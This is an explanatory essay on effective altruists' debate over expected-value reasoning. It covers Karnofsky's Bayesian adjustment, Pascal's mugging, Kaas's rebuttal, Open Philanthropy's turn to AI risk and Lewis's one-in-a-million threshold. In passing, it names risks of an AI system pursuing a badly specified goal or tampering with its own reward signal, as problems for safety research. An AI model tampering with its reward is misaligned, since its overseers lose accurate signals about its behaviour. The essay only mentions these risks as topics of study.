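# Effective altruists' debate over expected-value reasoning and whether the case for AI safety is Pascalian

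## Karnofsky's 2011 case against literal expected-value estimates

Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and calculation to try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. They often compare options by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose one programme is certain to save five lives, and another, at the same cost, has a 1 in 100 chance of saving a thousand. The second has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives. A donor who maximizes expected value picks the second, even though it has a 99 in 100 chance of saving nobody.

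The arithmetic becomes harder to accept as the stakes grow and the probability shrinks. The stakes are largest for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. If future generations count, preventing extinction is worth so much that a tiny chance of doing so can outweigh any ordinary good deed. Concern for those generations later became known as longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism adds that it matters most in today's most important decisions. Critics call an argument Pascalian when it relies on huge stakes to make up for a tiny or ungrounded probability, though they disagree about whether the fault is that the probability is tiny or that it is ungrounded.

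Around 2010 the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was raising money to reduce the danger from future AI. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors. He had met many people who thought saving humanity was worth so much that "any imaginable probability of success" made extinction-prevention charities the best ones to support. He responded in August 2011 in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*.

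The dispute that followed has focused mainly on AI, and participants have often conflated three questions: how large the risk is, how well grounded the estimate is, and how much one donor or worker can change the risk. Karnofsky wrote about the second, but he was concerned with estimates of what a donation achieves, so his argument also involves the third.

### Explicit expected value

Karnofsky criticized the practice of ranking options by a rough estimate without correcting for how unreliable the estimate is, which he called explicit expected value (EEV). People who reason this way usually admit that their figure is rough and comes from multiplying several guesses. But they say it is as likely to be too low as too high, so they treat it as the expected value.

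One of Karnofsky's examples was a 2010 defence of the charity Deworm the World by Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes giving to effective charities. Deworm the World spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes. Crouch assumed that the rest achieved nothing, so he divided a published cost of $3.4 per disability-adjusted life-year (a year of healthy life lost to illness or death) averted by 0.74 to get $4.6. This was still slightly lower than the best figure for tuberculosis treatment, so he thought donors could recommend the charity without finding out what the other 26% achieved.

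Later in 2011 GiveWell investigated the published figure and found errors that overstated the cost-effectiveness of deworming by a factor of about 100. Crouch's cautious allowance for waste had raised the cost by about a third. This is a single case, from a field where outsiders could at least check the calculations, but it illustrates Karnofsky's complaint well because Crouch allowed for an easily identified problem and missed the much larger errors in the published figure.

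Some of his objections needed no mathematics. In one example, you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but at that moment you make a wild guess that $1,000 for medical research would save two lives. If you followed EEV, you would let the child drown. In another, a new restaurant on the review site Yelp has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. EEV favours the new one, but hardly anyone would agree. Karnofsky trusted these intuitions more than the formal model he went on to build, and wrote that he would probably still oppose EEV if the model turned out to be flawed.

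### Pulling an estimate toward the prior

The restaurant case has a known remedy. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate ranked beers with this formula:

weighted rank = (v/(v+m)) × R + (m/(v+m)) × C

Here R is the beer's average review, v is the number of reviews, C is the average across all beers (3.66 at the time) and m is a constant, which the site had set at 10. The formula in effect gives every beer ten imaginary average reviews. A beer with three 5-star reviews then scores (3/13) × 5 + (10/13) × 3.66, or about 3.97, and one with a hundred scores about 4.88. With the same constants, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the old one about 4.70, so the old one would rank higher, which matches common sense.

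The ten imaginary reviews are a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution that expresses what one believes about a quantity before seeing a particular estimate of it. A Bayesian adjustment moves the estimate toward the prior, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. Karnofsky conceded that choosing the prior takes judgment even for beer. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for m = 10, and he believed that the rankings had changed dramatically when the site lowered m from some higher value. Choosing a prior is harder for charities, because nobody knows how much good the average charity does per dollar, and it isn't clear whether a deworming charity should be grouped with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charitable spending.

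Charities also have no "number of reviews", so he needed a more general rule. He asked Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, to write up the mathematics, and GiveWell published the derivation alongside the post. Suppose that the prior for the true value t is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An estimate e comes in, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s. Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves:

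exp[−(t − μ)²/2σ²] × exp[−(t − e)²/2s²]

The exponents add up to another quadratic in t, so the product is a bell curve too. Completing the square gives its centre, the adjusted estimate:

adjusted mean = (μ/σ² + e/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). For example, if the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the original estimate is 10 with an error of standard deviation 1, the two get equal weight and the adjusted estimate is 5. If the error's standard deviation is 10 instead, the original estimate gets a hundredth of the prior's weight and the adjusted estimate is about 0.1.

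Amodei gave the example of two men measured with a very imprecise instrument. Men's heights average 69 inches with a standard deviation of 3, and the instrument's error has a standard deviation of 30. The instrument reads 100 inches for Allan and 20 for Bob. The sensible estimates are about 69.3 inches for Allan and 68.5 for Bob.

A blog post from the same day, *Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011), applied this reasoning to forecasts of technological doom. It contrasted rough subjective odds that some future technology will destroy the world with the well-established odds of a large asteroid strike. On Karnofsky's analysis, the asteroid figure would get nearly its full weight, while the rough guess would barely change anyone's prior belief.

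### The mugging

Karnofsky also offered the rule as a solution to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a baseless claim dominates an expected-value calculation because its stakes are vast, despite its tiny probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, had named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In the post, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. That number takes six characters to write but is far larger than any quantity in physics. Yudkowsky could not justify a probability small enough to offset it, so the expected number of deaths remained enormous.

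Karnofsky set up his version as follows. Measure the value of actions in standard deviations of your prior, so that the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone claims that an action is worth X. The claim is so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X, so give it an error with standard deviation X. Then the rule yields:

adjusted value = (X/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

For large X this is just under 1/X. That November, in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky showed that the value peaks at 0.5 when X = 1, and beyond that point larger claims count for less. He found this intuitive: a threat to harm one person should worry you more than a threat to harm a hundred, which should worry you more than a threat to harm an unimaginable number.

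People often try to be careful by assuming a 99.99% chance that their whole analysis is wrong and multiplying the estimated value by the remaining 0.01%. Compared with the formula's adjustment, this flat discount is too large for some estimates and too small for others.

| Claimed value X | After a 99.99% discount | After Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
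| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The two columns cross at about X = 100. The discount is too large for ordinary claims below that value and too small to rule out absurd claims above it.

Three years later Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, described how thoughtful people end up in the bottom row. When asked how likely a donation is to save 10^50 future lives, they feel too unsure to name a probability below one in a million, because that would sound overconfident. Multiplying gives 10^44 lives in expectation, which makes them certain about where the money should go even though they began by admitting that they had no idea.

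### What the result depends on

Bigger claims count for less in the weighted average because the error grows with the size of the claim. If the error were fixed at 10 for every claim, the adjusted value would be X/101, which is heavily discounted but still rises with X without limit.

In a comment on the November post, Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, doubted that the error should grow as fast as X, and mentioned X/2 or the square root of X as alternatives. An error of X/2 moves the peak to X = 2 and doubles its height, and the curve still falls afterwards. An error of √X gives X/(X + 1), which rises toward 1 and never falls, so a mugger would gain little by exaggerating but would never lose by it.

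Karnofsky defended the straight-line relationship by arguing that a back-of-the-envelope estimate has about the same chance of being worthless however large it is (16% in his model), and that this chance stays constant only if the error is proportional to X. That seems right for a stranger's threat, where the number itself is suspicious. It is less obviously right when the stakes are large for well-understood reasons and the doubt is about another part of the calculation.

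In the November post, he also showed how a good charity could exceed the ceiling. If K independent estimates, each as rough as the first, all equal X, their combined error shrinks to X/√K, and the highest possible adjusted value rises to √K/2. Four such estimates double the ceiling to 1, and a hundred raise it to 5. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, effort should go into checking a charity from many angles, as GiveWell already did, rather than into refining one number.

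The shape of the prior also matters. A bell curve has very thin tails, so the chance of a charity lying more than four standard deviations above the median is one in tens of thousands, and the chance of it lying more than seven above is one in hundreds of billions. Carl Shulman, who worked on existential risk, cited these odds to show that a donor who really held such a prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination had done far more good than typical charity.

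Shulman then argued that the prior leads to an absurd conclusion. A few million dollars a year, over a couple of decades, had paid for tracking 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause an extinction like that of the dinosaurs. If humanity has a vast future ahead of it, that money did immense good. But the prior all but rules out charities that do immense good, so it implies that humanity has no vast future, which nobody should be able to learn by reasoning alone.

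Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was not literally right. He thought a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, was quite defensible, and he held that the analysis carried over to logarithms. It does, but only if the error is enormous. Suppose a typical action is worth 1, and the error in the logarithm is fixed and as wide as the prior. The median adjusted value of a claim X is then √X, so a claim of a million counts as a thousand, a claim of a trillion counts as a million, and larger claims still come out ahead. To bring back the falling curve, the error must grow in step with log X, so that someone who claims a million could easily be out by a factor of a million in either direction.

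Donating to prevent extinction looks more like an all-or-nothing bet than a noisy measurement, because the donation either changes the outcome or does nothing. If it yields X with probability p, its expected value is pX, which grows with X as long as p falls more slowly than 1/X. If p falls in proportion to 1/X, the expected value stays constant. Larger claimed payoffs have a lower expected value only if p falls faster than 1/X.

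Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009) shows both possibilities. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of that. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal still refuses because he thinks so large a payment is much less likely to arrive. His p is falling faster than X is rising. The mugger then claims magic powers and gets Pascal to fix p at 1 in 10 quadrillion, the chance that the mugger will keep any promise, however large. He offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, an expected return of 100 to 1, and Pascal hands it over.

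Karnofsky came close to this point himself in the comments on his November post. He wrote that the crucial question was whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He suspected that his conclusions held for any reasonable prior with that property, but said he had not proved it. Under a bell curve, the probability falls much faster than X rises, which is why his result looks so decisive. But he assumed this property, and his derivation gives no reason to think it holds for extinction. In that case, X is large because the future may hold a great many people, while the probability of having that impact depends on the hazard and on how a donation affects it. It is hard to see why that probability should shrink merely because more people might live later.

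### The exchange in the comments

In his first response, in August, Ord agreed with most of the post. He wrote that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next, and that Giving What We Can already made informal adjustments of that kind. He thought Karnofsky had blurred the policy of maximizing expected value, which was not very controversial, with the question of how to calculate it. He also objected to the use of normal and log-normal distributions. He wrote that they suit many quantities, but not Pascal's mugger or the catastrophic risks he had studied in a paper on flawed arguments.

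Karnofsky replied that critics had misread the prior, which covered the expected value of one's actions, not their eventual outcomes. He later explained the difference with the example of a naive investor. Several of a hundred investments by such a person may produce enormous gains, but Karnofsky would still estimate that each had a negative expected value. Similarly, a philanthropist can believe that extraordinary successes happen while doubting that anyone offering him one has identified it in advance.

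This greatly weakens the smallpox example, unless people could have known beforehand how well the money would work. It weakens the asteroid-tracking example less, because astronomers understood the hazard and the remedy before anyone paid for the search. Steven Kaas published a long rebuttal defending existential-risk work in 2013, and Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI.

Amodei thought that Ord's distinction missed the point. He read the post as saying that expected value may be the right goal in the abstract, but that writing down probabilities and payoffs is usually a bad way to pursue it because the calculations are too hard. He compared it to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on earth, which is valid in principle but useless in practice. He thought rough concepts such as good incentives or the rule of law often track the real answer better.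 He also warned that numbers are seductive, and that people seem to forget the caveats once the numbers are written down.

Jonah Sinick, a commenter who wanted to combine the two methods, replied that intuition has a worse flaw. The true value of philanthropic projects plausibly differs by many orders of magnitude, and unaided intuition often misses such differences. A donor who cannot tell a tenfold advantage from a thousandfold one will miss what matters most in choosing a project. Sinick saw no workable way to find the best projects without explicit calculation, which he thought especially useful for comparing work on global catastrophes with international aid.

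Amodei disagreed about catastrophes. Biological warfare was plainly an enormous potential problem, he wrote, but it seemed too far off for anyone to do much about it yet. The question was whether a donor could do anything at all, and a detailed cost-effectiveness model would not settle that. His objection shifted the argument to marginal contribution, the change in the probability of catastrophe made by one more person or donation, and it applies regardless of the size of the risk.

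Karnofsky sided with Amodei on method. He thought people could seldom make the proper adjustment with a formula, and he preferred to state an intuition openly and let others challenge it. A former GiveWell analyst objected in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* that this approach is hardly Bayesian. The analyst argued that anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation, and that someone who says he can't may have only ordinary good judgment, not a prior. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to calling the approach Bayesian than to Karnofsky's advice.

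GiveWell still works in roughly the way Karnofsky recommended. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023), it explained that it marks down doubtful inputs by judgment, without formal priors. For example, it counts only 13% of the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income. It also admitted that it does not know whether such adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth, since nobody observes the true effect.

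Karnofsky told readers on several sites that they were wrong to take the 2011 post as an attack on expected value itself or on charities that work against extinction. He aimed to do as much expected good as possible and considered himself risk-neutral in his giving, so he valued an even chance of saving two lives as much as saving one for certain. In the post he rejected one argument for working on existential risk, without judging the other arguments or giving his own views on the subject. In 2014 he added that the adjustment could not by itself rule out a charity devoted to averting human extinction, and that he had long considered reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause.

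Karnofsky was willing to act on small probabilities if they were well grounded. He would happily pay a dollar for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but would not give the dollar to a man in the street who merely claimed he could do it. Gregory Lewis discussed well-grounded tiny probabilities in 2022. MIRI disputed that its own case involved a small probability, and after reviewing the 2014 essay, it asked Karnofsky to add that it believed it was working on a high-probability risk.

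## The reply from AI-risk supporters and Open Philanthropy's change of course

In 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. His doubts were about the Singularity Institute, and he explained them at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

### The 2012 critique

The Institute expected that someone would eventually build an AI far more intelligent than any human, and that this AI would reshape the world to achieve whatever goal its programmers had given it. The Institute believed almost any goal would lead to disaster, so it wanted to work out in advance how to specify a "Friendly" one. Karnofsky thought this plan would probably fail even if the Institute carried it out well. Even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that an AI was Friendly,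 he would put the chance of catastrophe above 90% once someone switched it on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result itself. Nearly all software worked as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to do so too, and he thought such a tool could help safety research so much that it would make any earlier theory obsolete. He had already argued for the idea in a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute (GiveWell, 2011). Yudkowsky responded to this one objection in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) and classed the proposal as a kind of "planning Oracle".

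These objections concern the difference the Institute's work would make. Karnofsky believed that it would most likely make none, and that any effect it did have would be to increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents. Raising the stakes doesn't answer that objection. If a gift has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a two-in-a-million chance of causing it, the gift looks worse the more the future is worth. He put less weight on the usual doubts about how soon advanced AI would arrive and how powerful it would be. If those had been the only objections, he wrote, he would have found the Institute's scenario likely enough to justify investment.

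He was also troubled that so few people with relevant expertise had endorsed the Institute's arguments. He thought a good case should have won over more of them, given how much was at stake. He guessed that experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish.

Supporters still told him that even a tiny probability of success justified a donation. He again called this a form of Pascal's mugging, but noted that the Institute's most prominent figures, including Yudkowsky, rejected the argument too. For some time he had thought Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with the Institute's supporters. That may have been true of many donors he met, but it was not true of the Institute itself.

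### Kaas's rebuttal

The Institute, by then renamed MIRI, paid for the fullest reply to the 2011 posts, Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). MIRI had asked Kaas to turn readers' comments into a response, or into whatever synthesis he thought accurate. He argued that Karnofsky's adjustment makes existential-risk charities bad investments only if the prior almost rules them out from the start.

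Kaas first gave a simple case in which Karnofsky is right. A charity will probably do either nothing or 1 unit of good, but it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing 100 units. The 1-unit outcome contributes 0.5 to the expected value and the 100-unit outcome only 0.01, a ratio of 50 to 1. Then an analyst reports that the true figure is 100. The analyst is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random, so the report is four times as likely if the figure is 100. The ratio becomes 50 to 4, so the 1-unit outcome still contributes more.

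Karnofsky's bell curve penalises large claims far more heavily than this. The density at ten standard deviations from the centre is e^(−50), or about 2 × 10^−22, of the density at the peak. The evidence in his model is weak by comparison. Because the error in an estimate grows with the size of the claim, an estimate of X is only √e, or about 1.65, times as likely if the true value is X as if it is 0, however large X is. Large claims are therefore heavily discounted, because their prior probabilities are tiny and the evidence for them is no stronger than the evidence for small claims.

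To see how sceptical a prior would have to be in practice, Kaas treated each charity as an all-or-nothing bet, in which either the estimate is right or the money achieves nothing. His best-documented case was asteroid tracking:

- An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million.
- If such an impact would kill everyone, preventing it for a century saves about 10,000 present lives in expectation (taking the world's population as 10 billion) and a millionth of the value of humanity's future.
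- The search that ruled out an imminent impact cost about $100 million, which comes to $10,000 for each present life saved, plus a 10-billionth of the future.

International aid could save a life for about $1,000. Asteroid tracking is therefore equally cost-effective if a 10-billionth of the future is worth about ten lives, which would make the whole future worth about ten times as much as everyone now alive. Anyone who counts future generations equally would value the future far more highly. These figures are rounded, and Kaas expected later programmes to achieve less per dollar, but the estimates of the hazard and the cost rest on evidence that doesn't depend on the size of the future.

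His figure for AI was much rougher. Anna Salamon of the Institute had estimated in a talk that research on AI risk saved eight present lives per dollar in expectation. Kaas rounded this to ten cents a life, one ten-thousandth of the cost of saving a life through aid. AI research would then do more good per dollar than aid, even if future people counted for nothing, as long as the estimate had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. He suspected that Salamon's figure was too high, but not by a factor of 10,000.

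This is the weakest part of the rebuttal, because it relies on the kind of figure whose reliability Karnofsky had questioned. Even the published deworming figure was off by a factor of about 100. If Salamon's figure is a thousand times too high, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, and the argument then depends on the value of future generations.

### How much evidence a large claim needs

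Kaas also tried a prior that met Karnofsky's condition, with the probability of a large impact falling faster than the impact grows. It was a power law, a distribution with a much thicker tail than a bell curve. Let X be the number of lives that a charity saves per million dollars, with a minimum of 10 and an exponent of 1.5:

P(X ≥ x) = (10/x)^1.5

The chance of saving at least 1,000 lives is (1/100)^1.5, or 1 in 1,000. The chance of saving at least 100,000 is (1/10,000)^1.5, or 1 in 1,000,000. The larger impact saves a hundred times as many lives but is a thousand times less likely, so before any evidence, it counts for a tenth as much.

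Suppose an aid charity has proved beyond serious doubt that it saves 1,000 lives per million dollars. An existential-risk charity that claims to save 100,000 for the same amount has a higher expected value once its claim is more than 1% likely, since 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000. Raising the claim's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred takes evidence about 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. In Kaas's terms, a donor only has to narrow a million charities down to a hundred that include the best one.

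He thought this was feasible. Most of the million would be charities that were obviously not outstanding, such as those serving a single town. People also routinely find enough evidence to overcome longer odds. If you run into a friend in a foreign country, the prior odds against its being that person may be billions to one, but a good look at the face is enough to convince you. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, however, because a face provides extremely strong evidence almost at once, whereas arguments about the effects of AI research can't be checked against anything comparable.

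The exponent makes a great deal of difference. The table shows what happens when one claim is a hundred times as large as another.

| Exponent | Factor by which the larger claim is less likely | How much stronger its evidence must be to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | no stronger |
| 1.1 | 158 | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 times |

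Nobody in the exchange could say which row describes charities. With an exponent of 1 or less, the expected value is infinite before any evidence arrives, so the problem of Pascal's mugging returns. Karnofsky took that as a reason to reject such priors. Kaas replied that a probability has to come from a model of the world, and that people can't choose one merely because it leads to sensible decisions.

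The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a suitable model. Few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the prior chance of being one of them should shrink in proportion to that number. A claim to affect 10^50 future lives would then start with a probability of about 10^−50. Yudkowsky calculated in the comments that overcoming this prior would take 166 bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds. He called this "just 166 bits", and conceded that "just" was a strange word to use when another reader objected. However, Hanson's rule only cancels the size of the stakes. It gives large and small claims equal weight before the evidence comes in, so it can't justify giving larger claims less weight.

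Karnofsky replied that he agreed with Kaas's title and always had. He said the adjustment defeated only the case for a charity that relied on the stakes and made no strong argument for its impact. He added that ordinary aid also has long-run effects. If saving a life today slightly improves the far future, the gap between aid and existential-risk work narrows. Kaas had tried to quantify one such effect, faster space colonization, and found it minuscule. But Karnofsky also expected general progress to make extinction less likely, which Kaas's calculation left out.

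By the end they agreed that an existential-risk charity has to make a strong case for its likely impact, and that it can do so. They still disagreed about how strong the case had to be and whether MIRI had made it.

### The January 2014 conversation

Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, to discuss strategy the following January. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records his view that many arguments for work on global catastrophes were "right for the wrong reasons". He meant people who read Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, which argues that reducing existential risk matters far more than speeding up progress, and concluded directly that they should fund such work. The essay doesn't discuss whether others are already doing enough about the risks. A donor who doesn't know this cannot estimate what another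 dollar would achieve, however valuable the future is.

Yudkowsky endorsed the objection and offered to issue a joint statement. He and Muehlhauser were confident that the risks they worked on were neglected enough. Karnofsky guessed that they were right, but he wanted to investigate more causes first. Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he started funding work on dangers such as AI and bioterrorism. Karnofsky answered that it was less than Good Ventures, the foundation GiveWell was advising, had.

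They also discussed what to do when several models of the world might be right and one involves far larger numbers than the rest. In a plain expected-value calculation, that model determines the whole decision. An alternative is to divide resources among the models in proportion to their probabilities. All three agreed that multiplying big utilities by small probabilities was "not optimal", but they found problems with every explicit rule they considered. Karnofsky's organization later adopted something close to the proportional split under the name worldview diversification, which means putting substantial money behind each of several plausible outlooks.

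### What changed Karnofsky's mind

The Open Philanthropy Project began in 2011 as a branch of GiveWell that looked at causes outside GiveWell's usual criteria. Karnofsky described his change of view on AI in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). The most important factor was that the expert counterarguments he had expected never appeared.

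Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, without concrete reasons to dismiss them. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as MIRI but more carefully. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it attracted a great deal of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and none of the researchers he followed used his distinction between tools and agents. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them for what they do, also suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools.

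After hearing reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015, he concluded that the hidden counterarguments did not exist and that no established field had the relevant expertise. He did not, however, read the open letter that followed the conference as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

This was good evidence against his own theory of why experts had stayed silent. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, since experts who have not thought about the risk can neither refute it nor estimate it reliably.

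### The case in 2016

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that it would make AI a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance that it would arrive within 20 years at 10% or more "with moderate robustness", and at 1% or more "with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more.

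By stating the estimate this way, he told readers how far he expected the number to move, which addressed his own complaint of 2011. The evidence for the estimate was harder to inspect. In the survey of AI researchers that he considered most useful, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean), but he thought they had answered without much deliberation. He relied more on long technical discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three researchers who were also close friends. He acknowledged that they were not a representative sample and that he could not share everything his view was based on.

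The 10% is also the probability that a technology will be developed, and he expected its effects to be good on balance. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he discussed deliberate misuse and accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. His rough impression was that the overall likelihood of a catastrophic accident was not high, but perhaps high enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. He gave no figure for that likelihood.

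His case for neglectedness was more concrete. A large and growing field was working on AI, but only a few organizations focused on its risks, and their staff overlapped little with mainstream researchers. He knew of no other private funder on a similar scale except Elon Musk, who was then concentrating on OpenAI.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and work on it now "could easily be futile". He had come to think that some technical problems were worth studying anyway, such as how to stop a system from tampering with the signal that rewards it. Even if the early research proved useless, funding it would build a group of people who might be ready when the danger was closer.

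Open Philanthropy also asked to speak with 35 AI researchers it did not already know well, making a particular effort to reach sceptics, and spoke with 25 of them. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior staff at private laboratories. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. But a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had spent little time on the question. He considered the results only slightly encouraging.

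### Changed evidence or a lower standard

The more flattering reading of this reversal is that Karnofsky had always been willing to fund work on extinction if someone made a well-grounded case, and by 2015 someone had. His earlier statements support this. He took AI risk seriously in 2010, called existential risk a promising cause in 2012, and told MIRI in 2014 that it needed far more money. He also found that key people at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford generally tried to show that the scenarios they worried about had a probability of at least 1% or 10%, rather than arguing from infinitesimal chances.

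On the other reading, Karnofsky had relaxed his demand for well-grounded estimates. Open Philanthropy had adopted what it called hits-based giving, accepting that many grants would fail as long as a few succeeded spectacularly. Karnofsky wrote that it was prioritizing AI "because we see a risk worth taking", not because it was confident about the future. He said it worked in "an expected-value framework" and was interested in improbable outcomes with very large effects. He also judged that the stakes more than made up for a discount to 10%. This discount has the same form as the flat discounts he criticized in 2011, although 10% is much higher than 0.01%.

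The last part of Open Philanthropy's 2016 document shows that his standard did change. He had once thought that good ideas came almost entirely from feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. AI safety had hardly any feedback of this kind. He then studied the history of philanthropy, starting with a scan of 100 claimed successes, and was surprised by how many had worked roughly as planned with little feedback. Bell Labs and the US military research agency DARPA had produced great value with little competition or accountability. Jeremy Bentham had reasoned from simple premises to views on slavery, women's rights and homosexuality that looked prescient two centuries later.

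Karnofsky concluded that speculative projects built on careful reasoning had more hope of success than he had thought. He also said he would in future require less proof before deciding that people had ignored an unpopular idea rather than refuted it. In the terms of his 2011 model, he had raised his prior for speculative work, so the same argument for AI safety would now persuade him more. It was legitimate to revise his prior after learning new history, but his evidence was thin. A list of claimed successes can't show how often similar projects failed. He doubted that the largest foundations' successes were a lucky few, but he didn't provide a failure rate.

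He kept part of the old standard. He still thought it unwise to back an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws, and he still defended donors with little time to investigate who preferred GiveWell's top charities. But he now accepted arguments that had survived long scrutiny, where he had earlier expected expert endorsement or measured results. That scrutiny produced an estimate of the probability of transformative AI and a statement of how firm the estimate was. He offered plausible reasons and historical parallels for what Open Philanthropy's own money would achieve, but no estimate.

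Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and AI remains one of its main areas of work. Karnofsky joined Anthropic the same year. Two of the three friends he had relied on in 2016, Amodei and Olah, had co-founded the company. Karnofsky had listed, among the risks of his 2016 decision, that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might form an "echo chamber".

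## Gregory Lewis's one-in-a-million threshold, 2022

Karnofsky had defended Open Philanthropy's move into AI with probabilities of 1% and 10%. Some people who worked on existential risks gave lower probabilities and worried that they were being irrational. In _Most* small probabilities aren’t pascalian_, Gregory Lewis (2022) answered a remark he sometimes heard, that a risk was only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, "so me working on this is me falling for Pascal’s wager". Pascal's wager is an argument for religious belief that even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any worldly sacrifice.

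Lewis, who worked on existential risk, replied that if a risk is a hundred times smaller, work on it is a hundred times less promising, other things equal, but that this is no reason to dismiss the work out of hand. He accepted the worry in extreme cases. A 10^-20 chance of 10^40 units of value has the same expected value as a certain 10^20 units, but few people would treat the two as equivalent. He thought a probability of 10^-10 was reasonably Pascalian and one of 10^-2 definitely not, and he drew what he called a very conservative line between them at one in a million. He argued that people routinely guard against risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 and consider this prudent.

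### Engines, votes and asteroids

A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so a four-hour flight has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of a failure. Lewis put the risk of a fatal crash from engine failure below one in a million flights, and the latest such crashes he could find happened in the 1990s. Airlines still use aircraft that can fly on one engine, train pilots in simulators for engine failure, and have them plan for it before every take-off. Skipping the planning once would probably not cause a crash, so one briefing lowers the risk by far less than one in a million, yet most people admire the diligence.

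This is good evidence that people act on tiny probabilities when the precaution takes little effort and the gamble is repeated. If airlines make ten million flights a year, a precaution that removes a one-in-a-million risk of a crash from each flight prevents about ten crashes a year. But humanity can go extinct only once, and work on AI risk can take up a whole career.

Voting also costs little, but an election is closer to a single bet. Lewis took the chance of casting the decisive vote to be k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is. With more than 10 million voters, the chance is below one in a million. If the better party would benefit each person by an amount b, and the population is about as large as the electorate, one vote has an expected value of:

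(k/n) × (n × b) = k × b

The size of the electorate cancels out, so if b is $1,000, a vote is worth $1,000 to $10,000 to the public as a whole in a country of any size. Anyone who ignored one-in-a-million chances on principle would have to reject this reason for voting.

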